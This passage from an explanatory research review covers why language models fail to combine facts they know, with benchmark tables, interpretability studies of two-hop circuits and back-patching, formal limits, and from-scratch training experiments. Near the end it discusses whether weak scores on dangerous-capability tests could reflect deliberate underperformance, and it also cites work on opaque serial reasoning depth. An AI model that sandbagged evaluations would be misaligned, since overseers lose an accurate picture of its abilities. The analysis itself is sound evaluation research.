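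Training can widen the gap by raising scores on ordinary problems more than on chained ones. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised Gemma 2 9B's score by 22.8 points on ordinary problems and 4.8 on chained ones. Llama 3 70B instead gained 8.6 points on ordinary problems and 19 on chained ones. After the first 100 steps of training on solutions to ordinary school problems, Gemma 2 27B kept improving on ordinary problems but got worse on chained ones.

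GPT-4o's shortfall was 1.1 points, so chained school maths problems barely showed a gap in the best model of 2024. AgentCoMa was harder for commercial models, but the evidence is incomplete. Alazraki and colleagues published preliminary results for eight of them in an appendix and didn't report how often each model got both components right. The last column therefore gives the product shortfall, calculated from the other three columns.

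| | Common-sense question | Arithmetic question | Composed question | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 68% | 60% | 28% | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 76% | 68% | −13 |
| GPT-4.5 | 84% | 84% | 68% | 3 |
| o1 | 80% | 84% | 60% | 7 |
| o3-mini | 88% | 88% | 72% | 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 84% | 90% | 46% | 30 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 94% | 98% | 67% | 25 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92% | 94% | 71% | 15 |

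The Gemini shortfalls are similar to the gaps in the open-weight models. The comparison is reasonable because, for the open-weight models, the product of the two component accuracies is close to the actual share of questions with both components right. The OpenAI models look much better, but they answered only 60 early questions instead of the test set. GPT-4o got 72% of the early common-sense questions right, while Llama 3.1 8B got 81% of those in the test set. GPT-4o is the stronger model by most measures, so the early questions were probably harder or more ambiguous. With only 60 questions, each score is also uncertain by 10 points or more in either direction. These results can't establish that OpenAI's models had solved the problem.

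### Answering at once or in steps

Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, had a smaller gap than ordinary chat models in one study but not in another. Khandelwal and Pavlick found a conditional failure rate of 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for the reasoning model o4-mini. The rate was 41% for DeepSeek-V3 and 31% for its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. On AgentCoMa, the average accuracy difference was 27 points for six ordinary chat models and 30 for ten reasoning models.

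The prompts probably explain much of this. Khandelwal and Pavlick's format led ordinary models to answer at once, so only the reasoning models wrote anything before answering. In AgentCoMa, every model wrote out its steps. AgentCoMa also limited each reply to 2,048 tokens, and some reasoning models may have reached the limit before giving an answer. This may have happened to OpenThinker2 32B, which got only 62% of the common-sense questions and 71% of the arithmetic ones right, while Qwen3 32B got about 95% of each.

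In *Omanic*, Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested the same models with and without a chain of thought on 967 four-hop multiple-choice questions, each with at least one hop that involves some maths. One question asks which party in the home country of the author of *Candida* was founded N years before 1968, where N is the number of different three-person committees that can be formed from seven candidates. The author is Bernard Shaw, his country is Ireland, and there are 35 possible committees, so the answer is Fine Gael, founded in 1933.

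GPT-5.4 got 49% of the questions right when it answered directly and 71% with a chain of thought. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 55% to 73%. But some of the failures are due to missing facts or arithmetic errors, because the fourth component question is hard even by itself. Without a chain of thought, both models answered it correctly only about two thirds of the time.

Accuracy on questions where the models had answered all four components correctly is more useful. When the models answered these questions directly, their accuracy averaged about 60%, a failure rate of about 40%. A chain of thought raised accuracy by 21.9 points, so the failure rate fell to about 18%. Both failure rates are probably too low, because a model that fails to combine the facts can still guess the right answer from four options. If it guesses at random whenever it fails, the true rates are about 53% and 24%.

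The form of the written steps matters too, at least for small models. Hosseini and colleagues asked some models to solve the chained maths problems by writing a short Python program instead of an explanation in English. Mistral 7B solved about two and a half times as many problems that way, while Llama 3 70B improved by only 2%.

### Right answers without the parts

All these figures use component questions to determine what a model knows. Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, found many cases in which a model failed a component question but still answered the composed one correctly.

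The researchers supplied the facts in two documents, sometimes in different languages. One question asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. An English document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and a French one lists Temple as chief of protocol. The questions and documents were in English, French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. The main model was Gemma 3 27B. The researchers discarded any question their models could answer with fewer than two documents.

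They report "compositional failure" in up to 18% of cases. This is the share of wrongly answered composed questions for which the model got both components right, not a share of all questions or a conditional failure rate. The same measure gives 74% for AgentCoMa. The 18% comes from Chinese questions with Chinese documents. When at least one document was in a different language from the question, the figure was between 5% and 11%. A low figure doesn't mean the model combined facts well, since it can also result from many failures on the component questions.

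Meng and colleagues then asked the model the component questions one at a time and put its answers into the prompt before asking the composed question again. On the questions it had previously failed despite answering both component questions correctly, its average score for word overlap with the correct answer rose from 7% to 40%. It is strange that the score didn't rise further, because the answer to the second component question is supposed to be the answer to the composed question, so the model only had to repeat an answer already in its prompt. Some of the apparent failures may therefore be problems with scoring or wording.

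In the reverse case, the model got the composed question right but failed to identify the bridge entity when asked directly. With documents in mixed languages, this accounted for 12% of the correct answers to English questions and 33% of the correct answers to Chinese ones. Guessing is an unlikely explanation, because the questions were supposed to be unanswerable without both documents. The researchers also deleted parts of the documents and found that the first one contributed at least a third of the combined effect on the correct answer. So the model seems to have used information that it couldn't state when asked. (Some of these cases may again be due to scoring, for instance if the model gave the right name in the wrong alphabet.)

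The conditional failure rate leaves out every item with a wrong component answer. The model may have had the facts and combined them successfully on some of those items, and leaving those out would make it look worse at combining facts than it is.

### No single baseline

The table below shows several of these results on the same scale. The function-composition rates are published figures, and the rest are estimates from published accuracies, not corrected for guessing.

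| Task | Models | Prompt | Conditional failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 16 open-weight models | chain of thought | at most 3% |
| Bamboogle | the same 16 | chain of thought | at most about 18% |
| AgentCoMa | the ten larger ones | chain of thought | about 36% |
| AgentCoMa | the six smaller ones | chain of thought | about 59% |
| Function composition, four tasks | GPT-4o | immediate answer | 49% |
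| Function composition, four tasks | o4-mini | up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning | 18% |
| Omanic | average of several models | immediate answer | about 40% |
| Omanic | average of several models | chain of thought | about 18% |

The first four rows come from the same 16 models and the same style of prompt, so the task alone can move the rate from almost nothing to well over a third. Mixing different types of reasoning may be one cause, but Khandelwal and Pavlick's models also showed a gap when they had to add 100 and then double the result, and both of those steps are arithmetic. The remaining rows show that letting a model write out its reasoning can cut the rate by half or more on the same questions, although o4-mini differs from GPT-4o in other ways.

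A 35% failure rate on composed questions whose components the model can answer would be ordinary for a large open-weight model on AgentCoMa but very strange on MultiArith. None of these benchmarks provides a baseline for a test of hacking or biology. To get one, an evaluator would have to give comparable models the same questions and prompt, and score them by the same formula.

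## How a model combines two facts without writing out steps

When a model answers the Hamlet question immediately, it has to get from the play to Denmark and from Denmark to Copenhagen before it writes a word. Most large language models today are *transformers*, networks that process text in a fixed sequence of stages called *layers*. A hard question gets the same number of layers as an easy one. A model with 7 or 8 billion parameters typically has 32 layers, and one with 70 billion may have 80.

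For every token in the prompt, the model keeps a long list of numbers, the token's *representation*. In each layer, *attention* adds information from earlier tokens to each representation, and a *feed-forward block* then updates each one separately. Researchers think much of a model's factual knowledge is stored in the feed-forward blocks. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's representation to predict the next token.

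A layer can use only what earlier layers have produced, so layer 10 has no access to the results of layer 20. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) explains that a transformer can get a result from a later layer back to an earlier one only by writing it down as a token, which then goes through all the layers from the start. The model can't do this when an evaluator demands an immediate answer.

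Brown-Cohen and colleagues also estimate how many sequential operations a model can perform between one token and the next. They count the operations in the longest chain of elementary steps, such as additions and multiplications, where each step needs the result of the previous one. Their upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models run from 4,490 operations at 1 billion parameters to 11,662 at 27 billion. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, find that a similar measure closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. They quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

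Thousands of successive operations seem like more than enough to look up two facts. If models still fail at this, a general lack of depth is unlikely to be the reason, and it matters more which layers can do which part of the task.

### The proposed two-hop circuit

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied sentences such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They propose that a model completes the sentence like this:

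1. In the early layers, it identifies John Lennon at the token "Imagine".
2. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last token, "is".
3. In the later layers, it retrieves Lennon's spouse at that last token.

The researchers used a method called Patchscopes to see what a representation contains. They copied the representation of one token at one layer into the placeholder at the end of a different prompt, which lists names with short descriptions ("Leonardo DiCaprio is an American actor"). If the model then continues with John Lennon, the representation held enough information to identify him. This section calls an entity *readable* at a token and layer if the model can identify it this way.

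The team tested six models from the LLaMA and Pythia families. When LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, answered correctly, the bridge entity first became readable at around layer 8 and the final answer at around layer 17. To test the middle step, the researchers blocked attention from "Imagine" to "is" over seven layers at a time and checked whether the output changed. With this test and two ways of decoding the last token, they detected information passing between the two tokens in 71 to 97% of cases, depending on the model. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar order in a model trained under controlled conditions, where the bridge entity is present by about layer 5 and the upper layers then seem to begin the second hop.

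### When the bridge entity arrives too late

This circuit can fail even if the model has stored both facts. Every layer can use "Denmark" when the prompt names it, but in the composed question some layers must first compute it, so only later layers can use it.

Suppose a 32-layer model can retrieve capitals only in layers 12 to 18. If "Denmark" reaches the last token at layer 14, the next few layers can still retrieve Copenhagen. If it arrives at layer 20, the layers that retrieve capitals have already run, so the model may well answer "Denmark", which was the typical kind of mistake in Yavuz's tests.

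Yavuz also found that changing the activity of a few neurons can switch a model's answer from the right one to the bridge entity. One of the composed questions is about *The Lion King*, with Simba as the bridge entity and Scar as the answer. When Yavuz copied in the activity of 12 neurons from the run in which the model had answered the first component question, the model switched from "Scar" to "Simba". The same switch to the bridge entity happened in 26 of the 32 cases across three models, and never with 12 random neurons. But copying activity from an unrelated composed question also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect is general disruption.

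To check whether models resolve the bridge entity later when they fail, Biran's team compared successes with failures in which the model could answer both component questions. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity first became readable at layer 8.9 on average in successes and 11.9 in failures. The researchers say resolution is generally later in failures, but the difference varied by model. The delay was about 2 layers in the 80-layer LLaMA 3 70B, about 1 in Pythia 12B and close to zero in LLaMA 2 7B. In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in failures. The averages also leave out cases in which the bridge entity never became readable, which made up 22% to 59% of failures. On their own, these averages are weak evidence that late resolution causes the failures.

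### Back-patching

A better test is to take information from a later layer and run it through the earlier layers it missed. Biran and colleagues did this with an intervention they call *back-patching*. They ran a question the model had answered incorrectly and recorded one token's representation at a later layer. Then they ran the question again, inserted that representation at the same token in an earlier layer, and let the model continue from there. They didn't change the weights or reveal the bridge entity.

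The table shows how many failures could be turned into correct answers. The "first-hop token" is the token where the first hop ends, such as "Imagine".

| Model | Layers | Back-patching the first-hop token | Back-patching the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 66% | 56% |
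| Pythia 12B | 36 | 63% | 62% |

In the recovered cases, the model had the facts it needed, and earlier layers could use the representation it had built partway through. This suggests that the failures came from the order in which the network carries out its steps. Back-patching the last token worked slightly better in the LLaMA models, which may mean that the later stages fail more often than the step that identifies the bridge entity.

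Biran's team used a lenient rule for these percentages, though, counting a failure as recovered if *any* combination of source layer and target layer produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such combinations for each token, so some right answers could come up by luck. It would help to know how often some combination produces a particular *wrong* answer of the same type, such as the name of another musician's wife. The team also reports that back-patching kept 100% of previously correct answers correct, but under the same rule, an answer counts as kept if just one combination leaves it unchanged.

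Someone also has to know the right answer to pick the combination that works. The researchers therefore say back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions, and they expect a chain of thought to work far better. A model can't back-patch itself while it answers. So when back-patching recovers a failure, the model had the facts but didn't combine them in the single pass it was allowed. An evaluator who sees only the wrong answer can't tell this.

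### When the answer appears before the bridge entity

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found many cases in which the bridge entity did not become readable before the answer that depends on it, although it should if the model works through the hops in order. They used Patchscopes to test GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with two, three or four hops. They compared the first layer at which the final answer was readable at the last token with the first layer at which the first bridge entity was readable at the subject (the play, in the Hamlet question).

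Among the questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly and for which both the bridge entity and the final answer were readable, the answer became readable at a strictly earlier layer than the bridge entity in 37% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions. On average, though, the bridge entity came first in two-hop questions (layer 4.6, compared with 10.1 for the answer), as Biran's circuit predicts. The average order reversed only for Llama's four-hop questions (layer 5.6 for the bridge entity and 4.2 for the answer). In GPT-J, the final answer never came before the first bridge entity on average, whatever the number of hops.

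Some of the early answers may be accidents. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Patchscopes can produce noise when it reads shallow layers, such as the names of common countries and cities that happen to match an entity in the question. They filtered the outputs in several ways and still found the reversal in the four-hop averages. However, being able to read an answer at layer 4 doesn't show that the model uses it.

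Their explanation is that the model doesn't wait for one hop to finish before it starts on the next. In the shallow layers, the words of the question bring up many related facts at once, at several tokens. Deeper attention layers then select the answer from this material. For the Hamlet question, the words "capital" and "Shakespeare's Hamlet" might together make "Copenhagen" more likely before the model has settled on Denmark. Liu and colleagues write the chance of a correct answer as a sum over routes, which in simplified form is:

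P(correct) ≈ P(stepwise route) × P(every hop succeeds) + P(direct route) × P(correct given the direct route) + other routes

On this view, the two-hop circuit is the most common route, and a model can take several at once.

Researchers tested whether the early material affects the answer by disturbing the representations at particular tokens and measuring how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, disturbing the shallow layers at the last few tokens lowered that probability more than disturbing them at the subject, and the drop grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, the stronger model, disturbing the last few tokens had a much smaller effect than disturbing the subject. The direct route may therefore matter most in weaker models.

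Liu and colleagues also examined failures in which the model could answer every component question. These were common. By their counts, Llama 3 8B's conditional failure rate was 41% for two-hop questions and 59% for both three-hop and four-hop questions. They name two causes:

- **Too little recall.** A fact that the model gives readily when asked directly may come up only weakly in the context of the longer question.
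- **Too little extraction.** The right answer is present, but the deeper attention layers don't strengthen it enough. Its probability stays low or no higher than that of a bridge entity.

The evidence for both is that later entities were less readable when the model got the question wrong. This is partly expected, because a model about to give a wrong answer is unlikely to represent the right one prominently, so the comparison is more useful as a description of the failures than as an explanation.

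They also reinterpret back-patching. They argue that inserting a deeper representation into a shallow layer works because it strengthens a recall that was too weak, whereas Biran's team argues that it gives a bridge entity resolved too late another chance to be used. The recovery rates fit both explanations. An experiment could distinguish them by back-patching only the failures in which the bridge entity was readable early. If lateness is the problem, back-patching should help those cases least.

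### Stepwise and direct processing

In some tasks, the model may not produce an intermediate answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick examined Llama 3 3B on their two-hop tasks using the *logit lens*, which converts each layer's representation into a ranking of possible next words, as if that layer were the last. When the task was to give the Spanish translation of a word's opposite, the English opposite became prominent in the middle layers before the Spanish word replaced it. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name never appeared, even when the model got the year right.

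On a scale from 0 to 1 for how prominent the intermediate answer became, 82% of examples scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so most either clearly showed it or clearly didn't. Showing the intermediate answer was only weakly related to getting the task right, and accounted for 22% of the variation in accuracy across the 12 tasks with enough successes to analyse (r² = 0.22).

How the model represents the start and end of the task predicted the route much better. Models encode words as points in a space with many dimensions. In some tasks, moving the point for every starting item by the same distance in the same direction lands close to the right answer. The better this single shift worked, the less of the intermediate answer appeared (r² = 0.65). Four other models gave similar results. If one shift takes a film title most of the way to the director's birth year, the model may not need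 to identify the director.

The logit lens detects only information stored in a form close to the model's output words, so the director's name may be present even when the lens doesn't show it. Khandelwal and Pavlick therefore repeated the analysis with a version of Patchscopes and intervened on the representations directly, and the results supported the distinction.

The late-arrival explanation doesn't apply to direct processing, because if a model never computes the director's name, the name can't arrive too late. A wrong birth year must then have some other cause. Khandelwal and Pavlick saw a weaker intermediate signal in failures overall, but on closer inspection found little evidence that this weakness caused them. With direct processing, a model might have stored who directed *Cape Fear* and when Martin Scorsese was born, and still answer the composed question without using either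 fact.

### What the formal limits cover

Several mathematical results show that transformers can't compose functions under certain narrow conditions, but they don't settle whether a model that fails the Hamlet question is unable to answer it.

*Faith and fate* (Dziri, 2023) tested models on multiplication and logic puzzles, and reports that GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right but only 4% of four-digit ones. It adds that, "under reasonable assumptions", the probability of error approaches 1 as such problems grow. The simplest way to derive this result is to assume that errors compound from step to step, as they do when recall is unstable. With a 1% chance of error per step, a model would get almost no 1,000-step problems right but 98% of two-step problems, so this kind of argument can't explain a large gap on two-hop questions.

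Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, prove a limit for a transformer with a *single layer*. The prompt lists the mothers of *n* people, then the professions of *n* people, and asks for the profession of John's mother. The layer has *H* attention heads (units that gather information in parallel), each of which outputs *d* numbers with *p* bits of precision. If

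H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

then the layer can't answer all such questions correctly.

The proof works by counting. With *n* possible professions, there are nⁿ ways to fill in the second list, so it takes n log₂ n bits to specify one of them. The layer can pass only H(d + 1)p bits about that list to the token "John", where the answer has to appear. If that isn't enough, at least two different lists give the token the same information. Those lists must differ on at least one person's profession, and if that person is John's mother, the layer will be wrong for at least one of them. A single layer can't first look up John's mother, Helen, and then use the result to look up her profession, because both lookups happen at once.

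For a layer with 32 heads, d = 128 and 16-bit precision, the left side is 66,048, so the limit applies when there are about 5,300 people or more. The theorem also gives a minimum error rate of R ÷ (3n log₂ n) for randomly filled lists, where R is the shortfall in bits. With 10,000 people, this layer would get at least 17% of the questions wrong.

Peng and colleagues point out that the same reasoning can apply to a single lookup. If a prompt lists many birthplaces and ends with "where was Einstein born?", one layer can also fail when the answer has to appear at the last token. The theorem therefore doesn't establish a compositionality gap, because it doesn't show that combining two facts is harder than retrieving one. They also say that their result doesn't hold for more than one layer.

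Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extend the limit to several layers. Their task is a chain of *L* functions, all written out in a prompt of *n* tokens, in which each function takes the previous result and a new item from the question. A transformer with *L* layers can't solve it if

Hdp ≤ n^(1/2^(4L))

provided that *L* is very small compared with *n* (at most roughly log log n). One extra layer changes the picture completely, because a transformer with L + 1 layers can solve the task at a tiny fraction of the size.

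The exponent shrinks so fast that the theorem has no practical consequence. For two layers with the same dimensions as before, Hdp is 65,536, and the theorem guarantees failure only for prompts of about 10^1,233 tokens or more. Failure could start at much shorter lengths, but the proof doesn't establish that.

Neither limit covers the Hamlet question. The theorems are about long lists in the prompt, while a model that knows the capital of Denmark has it stored in its weights. The models that fail such two-hop questions also have dozens of layers, and by Chen and colleagues' result, a few layers are enough to chain two functions if the weights are right. The theorem doesn't establish whether ordinary training will find such weights. That has to be tested with experiments on models trained from scratch and on architectures that loop through the same layers.

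The limits apply even less to a deep model that reasons in writing. Chen and colleagues prove that a single layer of small size can solve their chain of *L* functions if it writes out *L* intermediate steps. Peng and colleagues show that for very long chains, the number of written steps one layer needs grows at least in proportion to √(n/(Hdp)). But a model combining two facts needs to write only one step, such as "Hamlet takes place in Denmark", and can then use all its layers to look up the capital.

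## How training determines which facts can be combined

Researchers train small transformers from scratch on invented facts to test whether ordinary training produces a model that can chain two lookups. Because they choose which facts the model sees and in what form, they can be certain that a particular combination is new to it, whereas outsiders can only guess whether a combination is new to a commercial model.

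### All the facts, but only some of the combinations

The experiment in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* uses 2,000 made-up entities and 200 kinds of relation. Each entity has 20 facts of the form "entity 0, relation 0, entity 1", which makes 40,000 facts. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on all of these facts and on 273,600 composed examples, each of which gives a starting entity, two relations and the final answer, but not the bridge entity.

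The composed examples draw on only 38,000 of the facts, which the researchers call *in-distribution*. The model also learns the other 2,000 facts, but these are *out-of-distribution* because they never appear in a composed example. For example, if a model is trained on the fact that the capital of Denmark is Copenhagen, but no composed example relies on it, that fact is out-of-distribution. The setting of Hamlet could still be in-distribution if the training data included a composed example about the currency of the country where Hamlet is set.

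The test questions are all new combinations. They fall into four splits, named for whether each hop is in-distribution (I) or out-of-distribution (O). The last column is for a modified model described later.

| Split | First hop | Second hop | Standard transformer | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-II | in-distribution | in-distribution | 100% | 100% |
| Test-OI | out-of-distribution | in-distribution | over 80% | 97% |
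| Test-IO | in-distribution | out-of-distribution | near 0% | 97% |
| Test-OO | out-of-distribution | out-of-distribution | near 0% | 84% |

The standard model first memorised the composed training examples. It started to answer Test-II questions much later, and Test-OI questions later still. After 3.5 million training steps it still couldn't answer the other two kinds, although it had learned every fact they require. It could use a fact it had only seen alone as the first hop but not as the second.

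The model had usually seen the bridge entities in the failed questions used as bridges to other answers, because on average 19 of an entity's 20 facts are in-distribution. It's as if a model could give the currency, language and population of the country where Hamlet is set, but not its capital.

### Why the second hop fails

The proposed explanation is that training on single facts teaches the upper layers a different task from the one composed questions require. When the model is asked for the capital of Denmark, the lower layers find "Copenhagen", and the upper layers only have to turn it into an output word. When the model is asked for the capital of Hamlet's country, the lower layers find "Denmark", and the upper layers must look up the capital. They have learned to do this for facts that appeared as second hops in the composed examples, but for other facts they have only learned to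 output an answer the lower layers have already found.

To test this, the researchers blocked attention between the relation and the position that holds its entity, three layers at a time. Blocking layers 6 to 8 reduced accuracy on composed questions almost to zero but barely affected accuracy on single facts. Blocking the lower layers reduced accuracy on single facts but barely affected composed questions. So the model does look up second-hop facts in its upper layers, above the layers it uses to look up single facts.

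The researchers also gave the upper layers the training they had lacked. They replaced the words in the out-of-distribution facts with the model's internal representations of the entity and relation, and fed these directly into layer 6. Accuracy rose substantially on both splits where the model had failed, even though this training added no new composed examples.

The first hop avoids the problem because the lower layers handle it just as they handle a single fact. But the upper layers can use the result only if the model represents Denmark the same way whichever fact led to it. The researchers tested this by replacing the bridge entity's representation with one of the same entity from a different fact. The swap usually ruined the answer early in training but usually didn't later, and accuracy on Test-II and Test-OI rose over the same period.

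### Running the same layers twice

If the lower layers can look up the capital of Denmark and the upper ones can't, one remedy is to run the lower layers again. A *looped* transformer does this by running the same four layers twice, feeding the output of the first pass into the second. (Back-patching does something similar by hand in a pretrained model.) The second pass can draw on whatever the layers learned from single facts, as long as "Denmark" reaches them in a form they can use.

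Sharing the weights seems to push training towards such a form. The researchers compared the bridge entity's representation at the start of the second pass with the one the model forms when it reads the entity's name. The similarity was 0.81 in the looped model and about 0 in the standard one, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

The table shows the looped model's main results, but in an appendix to the paper, the same kind of model scored only 80% on Test-OI and 60% on Test-OO. A looped model with a more modern, Llama-style design scored 54% on Test-OO. On real facts from Wikidata, written in ordinary language, the two designs scored 62% and 66% on Test-OO. The loop clearly helps, but it is uncertain how much.

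A loop is also not enough by itself. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, gave their models about two composed examples for each in-distribution fact, compared with about seven in the experiment above. A looped transformer, a standard one and a more elaborate looped design each correctly answered at most 1.2% of composed questions about entities that had never appeared in a composed example. The models also correctly answered fewer than a third of new questions made entirely from in-distribution facts, so they had barely learned to combine facts.

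Zhang and Chen's own design, Baton, turns the bridge entity back into the form of a word before the second pass, as if the model had read "Denmark" in the question. When training scored only the final answer, two of the three versions learned to answer nearly all the out-of-distribution questions. Results were much worse under ordinary language-model training, which scores the prediction of every word. The best version peaked at an average of 78%, then declined, and individual runs ended between 14% and 86%. It could still recall both facts during the decline.

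Another version of Baton never learned to answer such questions under ordinary training, apparently because two predictions conflicted. The composed sentences have the form "Hamlet's setting's capital is Copenhagen". After the words "Hamlet's setting's", this version has to work out "Denmark", but training pushes it to predict the next word, "capital". When Zhang and Chen stopped scoring that prediction, accuracy on new combinations of in-distribution facts rose from 2–4% to at least 99%. Accuracy on the out-of-distribution questions peaked at 81% or more, then fell to 13% or less.

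### Changing only how the facts appear

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, kept a standard eight-layer transformer and changed the training data instead. A composed question in this set-up has three positions, while a single fact has two, so "Denmark" and "capital" don't occupy the places that the second hop would use. The researchers therefore added a second copy of every fact with a meaningless placeholder in front:

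| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composed question | Hamlet | setting | capital | Copenhagen |
| Ordinary fact | Denmark | capital | | Copenhagen |
| Shifted fact | placeholder | Denmark | capital | Copenhagen |

The model forms the bridge entity at position 2 of the composed question and combines it with the relation at position 3. The shifted fact puts the same entity and relation at those positions, and it adds no information to the ordinary fact.

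With this change, the model eventually answered all the composed questions in which both hops were out-of-distribution. Without it, accuracy on those questions stayed near zero. Venuto and Venuto then removed parts of the change to see which ones mattered:

- **Shifting only the out-of-distribution facts.** The model failed on out-of-distribution questions.
- **Shifting all the in-distribution facts but only some of the others.** It succeeded on some out-of-distribution questions.
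- **Shifting all the facts but removing the composed examples.** It failed on every kind of new composed question, including those made from in-distribution facts.

The first result is the most surprising, because shifting the out-of-distribution facts should have been enough if the model only needed to see "Denmark" and "capital" in the right places. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the in-distribution facts act as a link because they appear both in composed examples and in shifted form. The model may therefore learn to process anything in shifted form the way it processes a second hop. This is plausible, but the paper reports only accuracy, so we don't know whether the upper layers look up the shifted facts.

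The complete success also came on a small, dense set of 200 entities, each with a fact for all 20 relations. With 2,000 entities and 200 relations, accuracy improved later and hadn't reached 100% when training stopped. Venuto and Venuto expect that it would with longer training, but they didn't have the computing power to check. On this larger set, shifting only some of the out-of-distribution facts gave no success.

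### People who never appear in composed sentences

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) used English sentences instead of symbols. They invented 100,000 people, each with attributes including a birthday, a birthplace, a university, a friend and an enemy. They trained the model on short biographies of all of them and, for half of the people, also on composed text such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford". The other half never appeared in composed text, not even as somebody's friend.

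The researchers then fine-tuned the model on composed questions about three quarters of the exposed people, and tested it on the remaining quarter and on the unexposed half. They tried nine kinds of additional text, and the table shows accuracy on composed questions for three of them.

| Additional text about the exposed people | Exposed people | Unexposed people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
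| Composed sentences that leave out the friend's name | 54% | 1% |
| Composed sentences that include the friend's name | 2% | 2% |
| Both kinds, plus the same facts as database-style entries | 76% | 1% |

With no additional text, the model answered 97% of component questions about the unexposed people. It could name a person's friend and, when asked about that friend by name, give the friend's birthplace, but it could not answer where the first person's friend was born. When it answered the component questions about unexposed people correctly, its success rate on the composed questions still rounded to zero in all nine conditions. Models with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters did equally badly, as did a Llama-style model of the smallest size.

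However, the model may have scored 76% on exposed people by remembering answers instead of combining facts. The sentence about Marcus Halloway states where his friend was born, so a model that has read it can recall the answer. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the model learned associations about particular people, not a general way to combine facts. That would also explain why nothing carried over to the unexposed half, and why accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1 or 2% for everyone.

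(One set of figures in the paper doesn't add up. For the best kind of text, it reports 99% accuracy on component questions about exposed people and 76% on composed ones, but only 60% on composed questions with both components right. If nearly all the components are right, the last two numbers should be almost the same.)

### Architecture or training data?

Both architecture and training data affect whether a model can combine facts. The looped model succeeds on data where the standard one fails, but the standard model also succeeds when its training data includes shifted facts. A standard transformer has separate weights for its lower and upper layers, so learning a fact in the lower layers doesn't make it available in the upper ones. Suitable training data can teach the upper layers to use the fact, and a loop can make such data unnecessary.

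Venuto and Venuto conclude that the gap isn't a fundamental limit of the architecture. Their experiment supports this for small, dense sets of facts, because a standard transformer learned to combine facts it had never seen combined. But a design that succeeds only when every fact is in a special format still has a weakness. Zhang and Chen's results suggest that ordinary next-word training can make the problem worse.

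It's unclear how far this applies to large language models. Their training text doesn't divide facts so neatly, and it surely contains many sentences that rely on the capital of Denmark without naming the country. But composed examples like these may be too rare for most facts. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, earlier work found that models needed about 5.4 composed examples per fact before they could answer even Test-II questions. A set of real facts from a popular two-hop benchmark provided only about 0.5. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether related facts that occur together in long documents could replace composed examples.

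The small models in these experiments had no incentive to fail, because their training favoured only correct predictions. They still failed nearly every question of certain kinds that required combining two facts, despite knowing both. A model can know two facts without having learned to combine them, in which case its failure is not deliberate.

The experiments also suggest that a model may have large gaps on specialised technical topics even when it isn't deliberately underperforming. Its training data probably contains fewer sentences that combine technical facts than sentences that combine everyday ones. If so, the model might combine everyday facts well but do badly on the material in a test of dangerous skills.

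### Training on composed questions after pretraining

After a model has learned from large amounts of text, developers usually train it further in a stage called *post-training*. *Composition Collapse* compares several kinds of post-training, using the double-gate protocol to count only questions whose facts the model reliably recalled. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions that combine two or four facts about historical events.

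In *reinforcement learning*, the model wrote eight answers to each question, and training made the better-scoring ones more likely. In *imitation*, it learned to reproduce either the correct answer alone or a written chain of reasoning followed by the answer. The table shows the conditional failure rate after each kind of training.

| Training | Two facts | Four facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 69.8% |
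| Imitation of answers | 19.0% | 63.8% |
| Imitation of reasoning and answers | 23.5% | 76.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.2% | 24.5% |

Recall of the individual facts changed by less than 4 percentage points, so the large drop after reinforcement learning wasn't due to better knowledge of the facts. The paper's conclusion that imitating reasoning can damage a model's ability to combine facts is less certain. The untrained model's four-fact result comes from only 53 questions, so its margin of error is about 12 points, which is larger than the increase from 69.8% to 76.9%.

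The improvement carried over only weakly to longer questions. The table shows further versions of reinforcement learning, the last two of which used more training and more adjustable weights.

| Trained on questions with | Two facts | Four facts | Six facts | Eight facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 12.0% | 69.8% | 78.9% | 81.1% |
| 2 or 4 facts | 4.2% | 24.5% | 59.5% | 74.2% |
| 2, 4 or 6 facts | 4.0% | 24.1% | 52.4% | 76.9% |
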